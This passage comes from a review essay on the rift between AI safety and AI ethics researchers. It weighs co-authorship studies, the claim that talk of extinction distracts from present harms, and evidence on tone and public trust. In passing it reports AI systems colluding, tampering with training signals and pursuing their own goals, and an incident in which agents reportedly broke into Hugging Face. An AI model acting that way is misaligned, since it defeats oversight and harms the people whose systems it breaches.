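The finding that the two fields publish apart more than chance would predict holds up, so the division isn't just a performance by a few loud people on Twitter. How far apart they are is less certain, given the doubts about the labels. Researchers in any two specialities mostly write with their own colleagues, but Roytburg and Miller compared safety and ethics only with scrambled versions of the same network, not with other pairs of fields. If machine translation and speech recognition had homophily of 80%, the figure for safety and ethics would look unremarkable.

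Even if the divide is more than rhetoric, co-authorship records can't show that rhetoric did no harm. People usually write papers with others in their own department or company who use the same methods. An engineer who stress-tests chatbots and a sociologist who interviews content moderators might never write together even if they admired each other. But contempt could produce the same pattern. A doctoral student who watches two professors insult each other online may decide to work with only one of them, and the records would look the same. Roytburg and Miller didn't separate the effects of discipline and employer from those of hostility.

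They also say that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". They base this on the overlap in subject matter between the fields. They didn't ask any of the authors what they believe, and researchers who study the same subject can disagree completely about it.

A comparison over time would be more informative. If hostility drives people apart, links between the fields should have become rarer after the pause letter in March 2023, relative to the growth of both fields. Roytburg and Miller's data included papers from before and after the letter, but they analyzed all the years together.

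### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers in each field say about the other, regardless of who wrote them. The October 2026 revision of their paper covers 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review, the websites of 35 organisations (such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute), and the work of some individual researchers.

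A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on both engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together.

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses the other field as a field | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent to discredit |
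| 2 | Names or cites the other field in passing | Uses topics from both as technical ingredients, or keeps the other field's concerns separate |
| 3 | Discusses the other field's positions, or the tension, as a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes the relationship or the other field's positions its central topic | Builds a joint framework that serves both |

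Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combine the scores into four modes. The counts below follow from the percentages that they report.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,700 | about 1,700 | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
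| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but the scores don't distinguish refusal from a narrow topic. Someone who writes about fairer loan decisions and has no reason to mention runaway AI gets a 1 for engagement, as does someone who avoids the subject out of dislike. Most papers in most fields are narrow in this way.

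"Radical confrontation" is an even more misleading name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as an active effort to discredit the other side, but the category includes any paper with high engagement and low integration. They did not ask the model whether a paper was rude. A paper that courteously explains at length why the arguments for extinction risk fail would probably fall into this category. A paper on another subject that sneers at "doomers" in its introduction would count as disengaged, because it mentions the other side only in passing. The 32 papers in the category are therefore one-sided arguments, some of which may be hostile.

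These papers make up 1.48% of the ethics papers (26 of them) and 0.34% of the safety papers (6). The imbalance fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to be quiet come from AI ethics, but differences in what the two collections include would produce an imbalance anyway. FAccT and AIES publish essays and social criticism along with technical work. Safety researchers often argue about other people's priorities in blog posts, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out because such posts usually lack the data needed for this kind of analysis. Byrnes's post about group status, for example, is missing. The TESCREAL paper and the reply to the pause letter are also missing, because they didn't appear at FAccT or AIES. Without these three texts, the count is a poor measure of how much confrontation there is.

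### How far can the scores be trusted?

A person also scored 272 of the papers to check the model's scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the human scores were revised in light of the model's reasons.

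One reason to do this is that the model may have picked up a paragraph that a tired reader missed. But a person who has just read a confident explanation of why a paper deserves a 3 is more likely to give it a 3, so the higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model's explanations were. The lower figures are a better guide to how two independent readers would differ.

Classification errors matter most for the rare categories. If 1% of the papers the model labeled disengaged were actually confrontational, the confrontation category would gain 34 papers and more than double in size. The finding that the great majority of papers ignore the other field would hold even if the error rate were much higher.

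### Do they study the same things?

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the two fields study partly different risks. For this part of their study, one of them read the titles and abstracts and tagged each paper with up to three risks from a long list. Bias in automated decisions was by far the most common risk in the ethics papers, tagged in 843 of them. Some subjects appear almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics researchers write about the surveillance of workers and about people who can't appeal against a computer's decision, while safety researchers write about AI systems that collude with each other or tamper with the signals used to train them.

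They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- AI systems whose workings people can't understand or explain
- badly specified requirements and capabilities
- unreliable tests and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

Safety and ethics researchers often study the same subject for different purposes. When ethics researchers ask for explanations, they usually mean something that a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, can act on. Safety researchers more often want to trace what happens inside the model so that they can monitor and control it. When a system faces conditions that differ from those it was trained on, safety researchers ask whether it still works, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair.

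The two fields come closer to making the same complaint about testing. Among the ethics papers, Eriksson and colleagues object that many benchmarks lack "a clear definition of what they claim to measure". On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined tools meant to detect whether a language model represents a sentence as true, and found that such a tool might only be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not". About three-quarters of the papers outside the disengaged category discuss what tests can prove, and the share is almost the same in both fields.

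A solution in one field sometimes creates a problem in the other. Weidinger and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, note that methods for reducing toxic speech from language models have biased those models against marginalised groups. Neither field can properly address this alone.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked at the positions taken in the 163 papers outside the disengaged category. A model recorded a stance each time a paper dealt seriously with a risk or safeguard, 1,254 times in all. In 71% of cases the paper endorsed it, meaning it treated the risk as serious or recommended the safeguard. In another 26% it did so with conditions. It contested the risk or safeguard outright in only 1.36% of cases, or about 17.

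The high figure is weak evidence of agreement between the fields, because papers mostly discuss risks that their authors already worry about. An ethics paper that treats discrimination as serious counts as an endorsement, and so does a safety paper that treats loss of control as serious, even if each author thinks the other is wasting time. The figure would be more useful if it covered only how each field's papers assess the risks that the other field emphasises.

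About 44% of the papers in each of the confrontation and bridging groups discuss how people should talk about catastrophe. Of the study's 15 themes, 14 showed no significant difference in frequency between any of the three smaller categories. The confrontation group has only 32 papers, so the study could easily miss a moderate difference. Still, there is no sign that people avoid confrontation by avoiding the subject of extinction.

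The wording of papers in the two fields has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making everyone's prose more similar. If so, some of the convergence doesn't reflect a change in ideas.

### What about social media?

Academic papers are a poor place to look for insults, because reviewers and editors tend to remove them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss discussions on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. They also say that shallow exchanges on social media harden divisions and put off newcomers. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Johnson reports, also from observation rather than measurement, that the debates between the communities are "strongly evident" on Twitter, at conferences and in public bets between researchers.

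Hostility online is hard to measure. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) describes how researchers used sentiment-scoring software to follow the argument on Twitter about an open letter on AI training. The scores didn't show a change in the conversation that the researchers could see for themselves, so they had to track keywords instead. Sentiment is also a crude substitute for tone, since a polite warning about extinction is full of negative words.

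In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured hostility more directly. They collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. Twenty-one of these exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and the other four discuss AI in general. After removing deleted and very short posts, they had a language model label about 336,000 of them. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Strong criticism of AI or of a company didn't count unless it became insulting. On a sample that people had also labelled, the model found 79% of the posts they considered toxic, and they agreed with 73% of its toxic labels.

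By this measure, 30.0% of posts were toxic in the communities devoted to the conflict, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. In the general communities, two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked AI systems or companies. In communities that support AI, two-thirds attacked people who oppose it, for instance as "clueless fools". In communities that oppose AI, 47% attacked AI's supporters.

Zhang and colleagues also found that big news brought more posts but hardly changed their tone. In March 2025, during arguments about AI images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, posts in the conflict communities rose by 141%, but the share of toxic posts stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April.

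Applying these percentages to AI safety and AI ethics would be a mistake. Many of the Reddit communities are about AI art, and people presumably join them to argue. r/AIDangers, the community whose name comes closest to the safety community's worries, supplied only 1,467 of the roughly 65,000 conflict posts that the model labelled. Zhang and colleagues also labelled only the posts that start a discussion, not the replies, where much of the quarrelling presumably happens. They sorted people by whether they are for or against AI, so a safety researcher who wants a moratorium and an ethics researcher who wants to ban facial recognition could both count as "anti-AI people". If one insulted the other, the labels wouldn't show which community the insult came from.

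## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, VentureBeat asked AI researchers about it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face pointed to a tweet in which Gebru had likened the constant talk of existential risk to a DDoS attack, which floods a server with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Jernite added that attention to existential risk "takes the air out of more pressing issues".

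The complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms assumes that the amount of attention is fixed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made the complaint more carefully, telling VentureBeat that worry is "in infinite supply" but that research funding and attention are limited. Sara Hooker, who headed the nonprofit Cohere for AI, said that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference that month, yet the public debate treated it as the dominant view. She thought this took visibility and resources from people who study the models that millions already use.

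Against the editorial in Nature, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the common reply that people can care about both kinds of risk. This doesn't answer Riedl, who had already granted the point, because a ministry that cares about both must still divide one budget between them.

The distraction claim is that present harms get less attention, money or policy effort than they would if people talked less about extinction. This compares the real world with one that nobody can observe. Growing concern about discrimination doesn't refute the claim, because interest in almost everything to do with AI grew after the release of ChatGPT, and concern about discrimination might have grown faster with less talk of extinction.

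In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider several alleged effects of extinction talk, such as tech executives dominating policy debates. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they concede that some trade-offs are real. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. An unsupported argument may also still be true, and the amount of support depends on which of four claims a critic is making.

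| Claim | What extinction talk would have to reduce |
|---|---|
| Public concern | How much ordinary people worry about present harms |
| Media coverage | How much space news outlets give to them |
| Research money | What funders and companies spend on studying and preventing them |
| Policy attention | How much effort governments put into them |

### Public concern

The best evidence on any of the four comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

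Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

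Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

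| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
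| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven effects on people's views of immediate risks were also positive, although only one of those was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, we would expect these effects to be negative.

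The exception is the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the future importance of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as a critic would predict. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. The third experiment's result implies a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. The results might differ because half the participants in the second experiment were British, or because each person in it rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The paper's title and the passages that repeat its claim are therefore a little too confident. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful at the end of their results, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction.

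In the third experiment, participants overall considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took "existential" literally, since existential risks involve the end of humanity.

A more basic problem with using ratings to test for distraction is that someone can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, and so avoid the choice that Riedl was worried about. Rankings force that choice, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some in their first two experiments, but the main text of their short paper reports no effects for them. By 2024, the control group had also been exposed to more than a year of news about extinction. The experiments therefore measure the immediate effect of five more headlines on people who have already heard the warning. They can't show how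 a minister's priorities change over several years of briefings.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes only the limited claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

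A student on an AI safety course ran a much smaller test, surveying 82 students about AI safety and AI bias and varying which topic came first. Those who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it (a standardised effect of 0.23). Those who answered the bias questions first were no less concerned about safety. Students who worried more about one topic also tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28).

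This is weak evidence. With about 41 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate distraction effect. The student compared three measures in both directions, and only one of the six comparisons gave a significant result. If the headings had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result. The correlation may only mean that some people worry more in general.

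### Media coverage

Hooker's impression that extinction dominated public debate was reasonable in May 2023, but it doesn't describe press coverage over a longer period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative impacts, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the harms into categories, and one article could fall into several.

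Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, nearly twice the share for existential risks. Environmental harm appeared least often, in 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm much less.

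*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also finds that journalists put more emphasis on tangible harms to society than research papers do. So the press did not write only about extinction, at least in those years. But a count of articles gives a passing mention on an inside page the same weight as a front-page story. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and the newspapers that ministers read often have paywalls. Their totals also cover the whole period, while the distraction claim is about change over time.

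*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) gives the critics some support. It finds that coverage shifted towards warnings after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones. A reader of such an article learns that AI is dangerous but not that a landlord's software may have turned down her application. This vagueness could weaken attention to present harms even as the number of articles warning about AI grows. But vague writing has many causes, so it would be hard to blame this on extinction talk alone.

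All of these data also predate the events of September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation warning got more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million. If extinction talk can crowd out other news, the effect should appear in coverage from autumn 2026, but nobody has yet published a count of that coverage.

### Research money

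Talk of extinction is more likely to divert money than worry from present harms, because a funder can't spend the same dollar twice. But according to Leclerc, most outside funding for AI safety comes from one philanthropic funder that cares about extinction. If that funder would never have paid for research on biased hiring, its safety grants took nothing from that research. The claim that safety work diverts money can only be true if both kinds of work draw on the same resources, such as a government research budget, a university's hiring plan or a company's payroll.

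Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 review of indirect evidence Swoboda and colleagues rely on, looked at grants to AI ethics organisations. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety side. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after extinction risk from AI had been in the news that spring, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

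The $500 million for Humanity AI in 2025 is further evidence that extinction talk didn't stop large donors from paying for work on democracy and labour. It might even have helped by making AI a fashionable cause, though nobody has shown this. But these donors were already sympathetic, and Grunewald chose two of them because they were major funders of AI ethics, so their giving is weak evidence about what happens when safety and ethics compete for the same money.

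Critics have better evidence about companies. In the cuts that Lazar and Nelson described, the employers that shrank their teams working on present harms were also paying for safety research. Each employer controlled both budgets, so safety research could have displaced work on present harms. But a company that wanted to save money or avoid embarrassing findings could have cut those teams anyway. Companies don't publish the internal budgets or managers' reasons for the cuts that would be needed to tell which happened.

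### Policy attention

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the boldest version of the policy claim. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. He writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more evidence of harm, whereas AI companies talk about future catastrophes to make current problems look small. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

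His chronology shows that extinction got onto the agenda, but not that discrimination dropped off it as a result. His account of March 2023 is also hard to reconcile with the record. He treats the pause letter as a manoeuvre by AI executives against the Act, but the heads of the biggest AI companies didn't sign the letter, and the Future of Life Institute supported the Act.

The Act did get weaker. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and lending, which matter a great deal to AI ethics researchers. The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so legislators hadn't entirely lost interest in present harms. Kayser-Bril's case would be much stronger if he could name officials who cited extinction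 as a reason for delay.

Grunewald's evidence on policy is mixed too. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts legislators' attention, called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days after Biden issued the order, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that existential risk crowds out other concerns. He adds that an international summit might sensibly concentrate on global dangers and leave local ones to national governments, as climate summits do.

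A much larger count covers the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them. These are eight of the 24 risks.

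| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

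The risks that came up most often were security weaknesses, failures of governance (267 documents) and AI systems that aren't capable or robust enough (261). AI that pursues its own goals came up as often as environmental harm and less than half as often as discrimination. It should be near the top if talk of extinction had taken over discussion in Washington. A critic could fairly answer that dangerous capabilities, which safety researchers also care about, came up more often than discrimination, but someone can worry about a model that helps hackers without thinking about extinction.

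The count has limits, most of which Hung and colleagues acknowledge. It gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a law. It leaves out general laws, including those against discrimination, that apply to AI without mentioning it. It also combines six years into one total without comparing the periods before and after the spring of 2023, which is the comparison needed to test the distraction claim. Hung and colleagues have the dates of the documents, so they or someone else could make that comparison.

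### Could extinction talk help?

Some people in AI safety reject the distraction claim and think that alarm about extinction brings attention to every other problem with AI. Byrnes assumes something similar in remarking that news of one police scandal creates interest in another. The evidence for this view is thin. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, extinction headlines slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, but in the third the effect was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment. The student survey found one effect in the same direction.

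Grunewald also used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in 14 topics, people and organisations connected with AI ethics. His statistical model allowed for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright and for "AI ethics" fell. He admits that the model surely omits relevant causes. Searches for Bender also don't necessarily reflect interest in exploited workers, since many people may have looked her up because journalists quoted her on extinction.

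In 2023, after the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own letter about AI. They were sceptical of the pause letter's talk of existential risk, but may have sped up work on the AI Act. If so, the warning helped to produce rules on present harms through politicians who doubted it. The Parliament was already working on the Act, so this effect is uncertain.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organisations, argue that campaigns built on existential risk haven't produced lasting public action. They tested messages on the public and found that people responded more to harms closer to home, such as lost jobs. If talk of extinction moves few people, it is unlikely to draw much attention away from other causes or to win support for them, which weakens the arguments of both sides.

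Even if attention to one danger spreads to the other, the two communities' remedies can conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of training data. Someone worried about bias might want companies to spend their effort on cleaning it, while someone worried about loss of control might think this useless against that danger. Similarly, limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies could slow a reckless race, but it could also concentrate power in those companies, an objection Jernite raised in 2023. The problem in such cases is that the safety community's proposals may make present harms worse, not that they distract from them, and this problem deserves a separate argument.

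Grunewald came to doubt that the question of distraction was worth so much effort. He thinks people would stop arguing about which risk distracts from the other if they agreed on how large each one is. But Riedl's complaint would still apply, because two researchers who agree on the probabilities can compete for the same grant.

The evidence clearly weakens the claim about public concern, at least in the short term. It also weakens the claim that extinction dominated news coverage up to late 2024, but it doesn't show what coverage would have looked like without talk of extinction. Neither side has shown whether such talk moved research money or legislators' time away from present harms, the claims that always mattered more to Riedl. Company budgets and dated legislative records could be more useful for settling those claims than another survey of public concern.

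## How does tone affect public trust in people who warn about AI?

People who hear a warning about AI judge whether the speaker is knowledgeable, honest and well-meaning. They also decide whether the warning is true and whether to support the government policies the speaker proposes. The same tone might improve some of these opinions and worsen others. For example, a scientist who sounds frightened may seem more sincere but less careful.

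People can support action on AI without believing the warnings about it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes Engagious' focus groups with American liberals and conservatives in July and August. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

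### How far do people trust AI scientists?

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked panels of American adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and higher is more favourable in every row below.

| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
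|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Respondents rated AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. They rated AI scientists fairly well on skill but much lower on honesty and goodwill, and were most critical of the unintended consequences of their work.

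The survey asked about AI scientists, whom most people probably picture as building AI rather than warning about it. Someone who distrusts them because their inventions may get out of control already partly agrees with the warnings. Low trust in AI scientists might therefore help a critic from outside the industry and hurt an insider such as Amodei.

Public trust also depends on who employs a researcher. The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* reports that 87% of the British public trusted university scientists to follow rules and regulations, while only 48% trusted scientists in private companies to do so, down from 57% in 2019. These figures cover all sciences, but a poll on AI also found distrust of developers. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries.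 According to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, 42% thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought that they do. A researcher at an AI company therefore starts with less public trust than a professor, whatever their tone.

### Does the wording of a warning matter?

Gebru and her co-authors argued in 2023 that humanlike descriptions of AI mislead people and shift blame from companies to software. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans articles explaining either language models or systems that recommend films and products. About half read versions with humanlike wording, such as a remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do".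 The rest read versions without such wording, in which the remark was that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. The humanlike wording made little or no difference. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including all those about blame, and was unclear on the remaining one. For language models alone, the evidence was also unclear on loss of control.

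This weakens the complaint as it applies to one article's effect on one reader. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence about the effect of years of headlines.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles on catastrophic risk and other large harms, including a warning that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". These readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety tests. The evidence for the first change is very strong. The researchers calculated that the data fit a change of opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. For safety tests the ratio was 37, and participants answered different questions before and after reading, which may account for part of the shift. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether these readers became more afraid of losing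 control of AI.

Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. That is plausible, but the Doomsday articles differed from the others in both substance and style, and nobody read a calm version of them. The questions were also about AI rather than the people warning about it, so the answers can't show whether readers thought those people were honest, wise or hysterical.

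Trippenbach and colleagues have the most direct evidence on willingness to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The subject of a message mattered more than the tactic it used. This method only ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place may still have persuaded some people.

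Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk came last because reminders of death make people defensive. They think people may therefore dismiss the danger when they hear a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies," the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But their test didn't measure defensiveness, and existential risk could have come last because people find it unlikely or remote. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement on extinction, and the two most common reasons were objections to the claim rather than to the people who signed it. The most common was that other problems were more pressing, and the next, which 23.4% mentioned, was that AI wouldn't cause extinction.

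Stark warnings don't repel everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Soares co-wrote, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about his book. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI, if nobody restrains its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among people who knew least beforehand. But an audience that starts at 50% is not typical, and the survey had no comparison group. Wilson reports on the Effective Altruism Forum that 79% of participants in his pilot study said they felt more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risk. People may exaggerate such self-reported changes to please the researcher.

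Engagious came closest to comparing different grounds for the same warning. In the first round, its script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' worries with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

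However, between rounds the firm also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and changed the script to admit that the danger sounded like science fiction. It didn't assign people to scripts at random either. Its results therefore only suggest that a real incident persuades people better than a famous name does.

The speaker may matter less on some subjects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. Negative messages raised support for regulation, and it made little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither messenger was selling AI, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to the same warning from an AI company executive.

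### Aggressive language and fear

Research on other subjects comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. In *Hot topics in science communication* (2019), the psychologists Lars König and Regina Jucks had people watch a scientific debate online. They varied whether one speaker used neutral or aggressive language, and whether he was introduced as a scientist or a lobbyist. Viewers trusted him less and found his information less credible when he used aggressive language. They also trusted him less when he was introduced as a lobbyist, but they didn't find his information any less credible.

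If this holds for AI, a speaker loses more trust by showing contempt than by working for an AI company. But this would apply only to viewers who hadn't already taken a side, and most people reading an argument on Twitter have. Someone who already despises AI companies may enjoy hearing a critic insult them and trust her more for it. The speaker's tone would also have to be aggressive. Many exchanges between people in AI safety and AI ethics are, but most public warnings about extinction are alarmed and don't insult anybody.

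Research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, is relevant to alarmed warnings. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers and found that fear appeals had, on average, a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (a standardised effect of 0.29). They worked better when the message also told people what they could do about the danger. The analysis found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, which is some evidence against the theory that talk of death drives people away.

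Much of the research on fear appeals concerns health risks that people can often reduce by changing their own habits, such as smoking. Changing their habits won't stop an AI company from training a model, so for the result to apply to warnings about AI, people would have to believe that writing to a politician or supporting a law could make a difference. Fear appeals also usually describe a danger that experts agree on, and experts disagree about extinction from AI. The studies measured whether people followed the advice, so they don't show whether people lose trust in a speaker who frightens them.

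People also know very little about most of the scientists they hear from. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Americans encounter scientists mainly through news reports, films and television, and often can't name a living one. Many people who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 had presumably never heard of him, so they could judge him only by his tone, his employer and his decision to leave.

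### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products for profit. Besides the charges of criti-hype and distraction, critics accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture. If governments think AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they may let only a few large companies build it. Scott Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular version of the suspicion.

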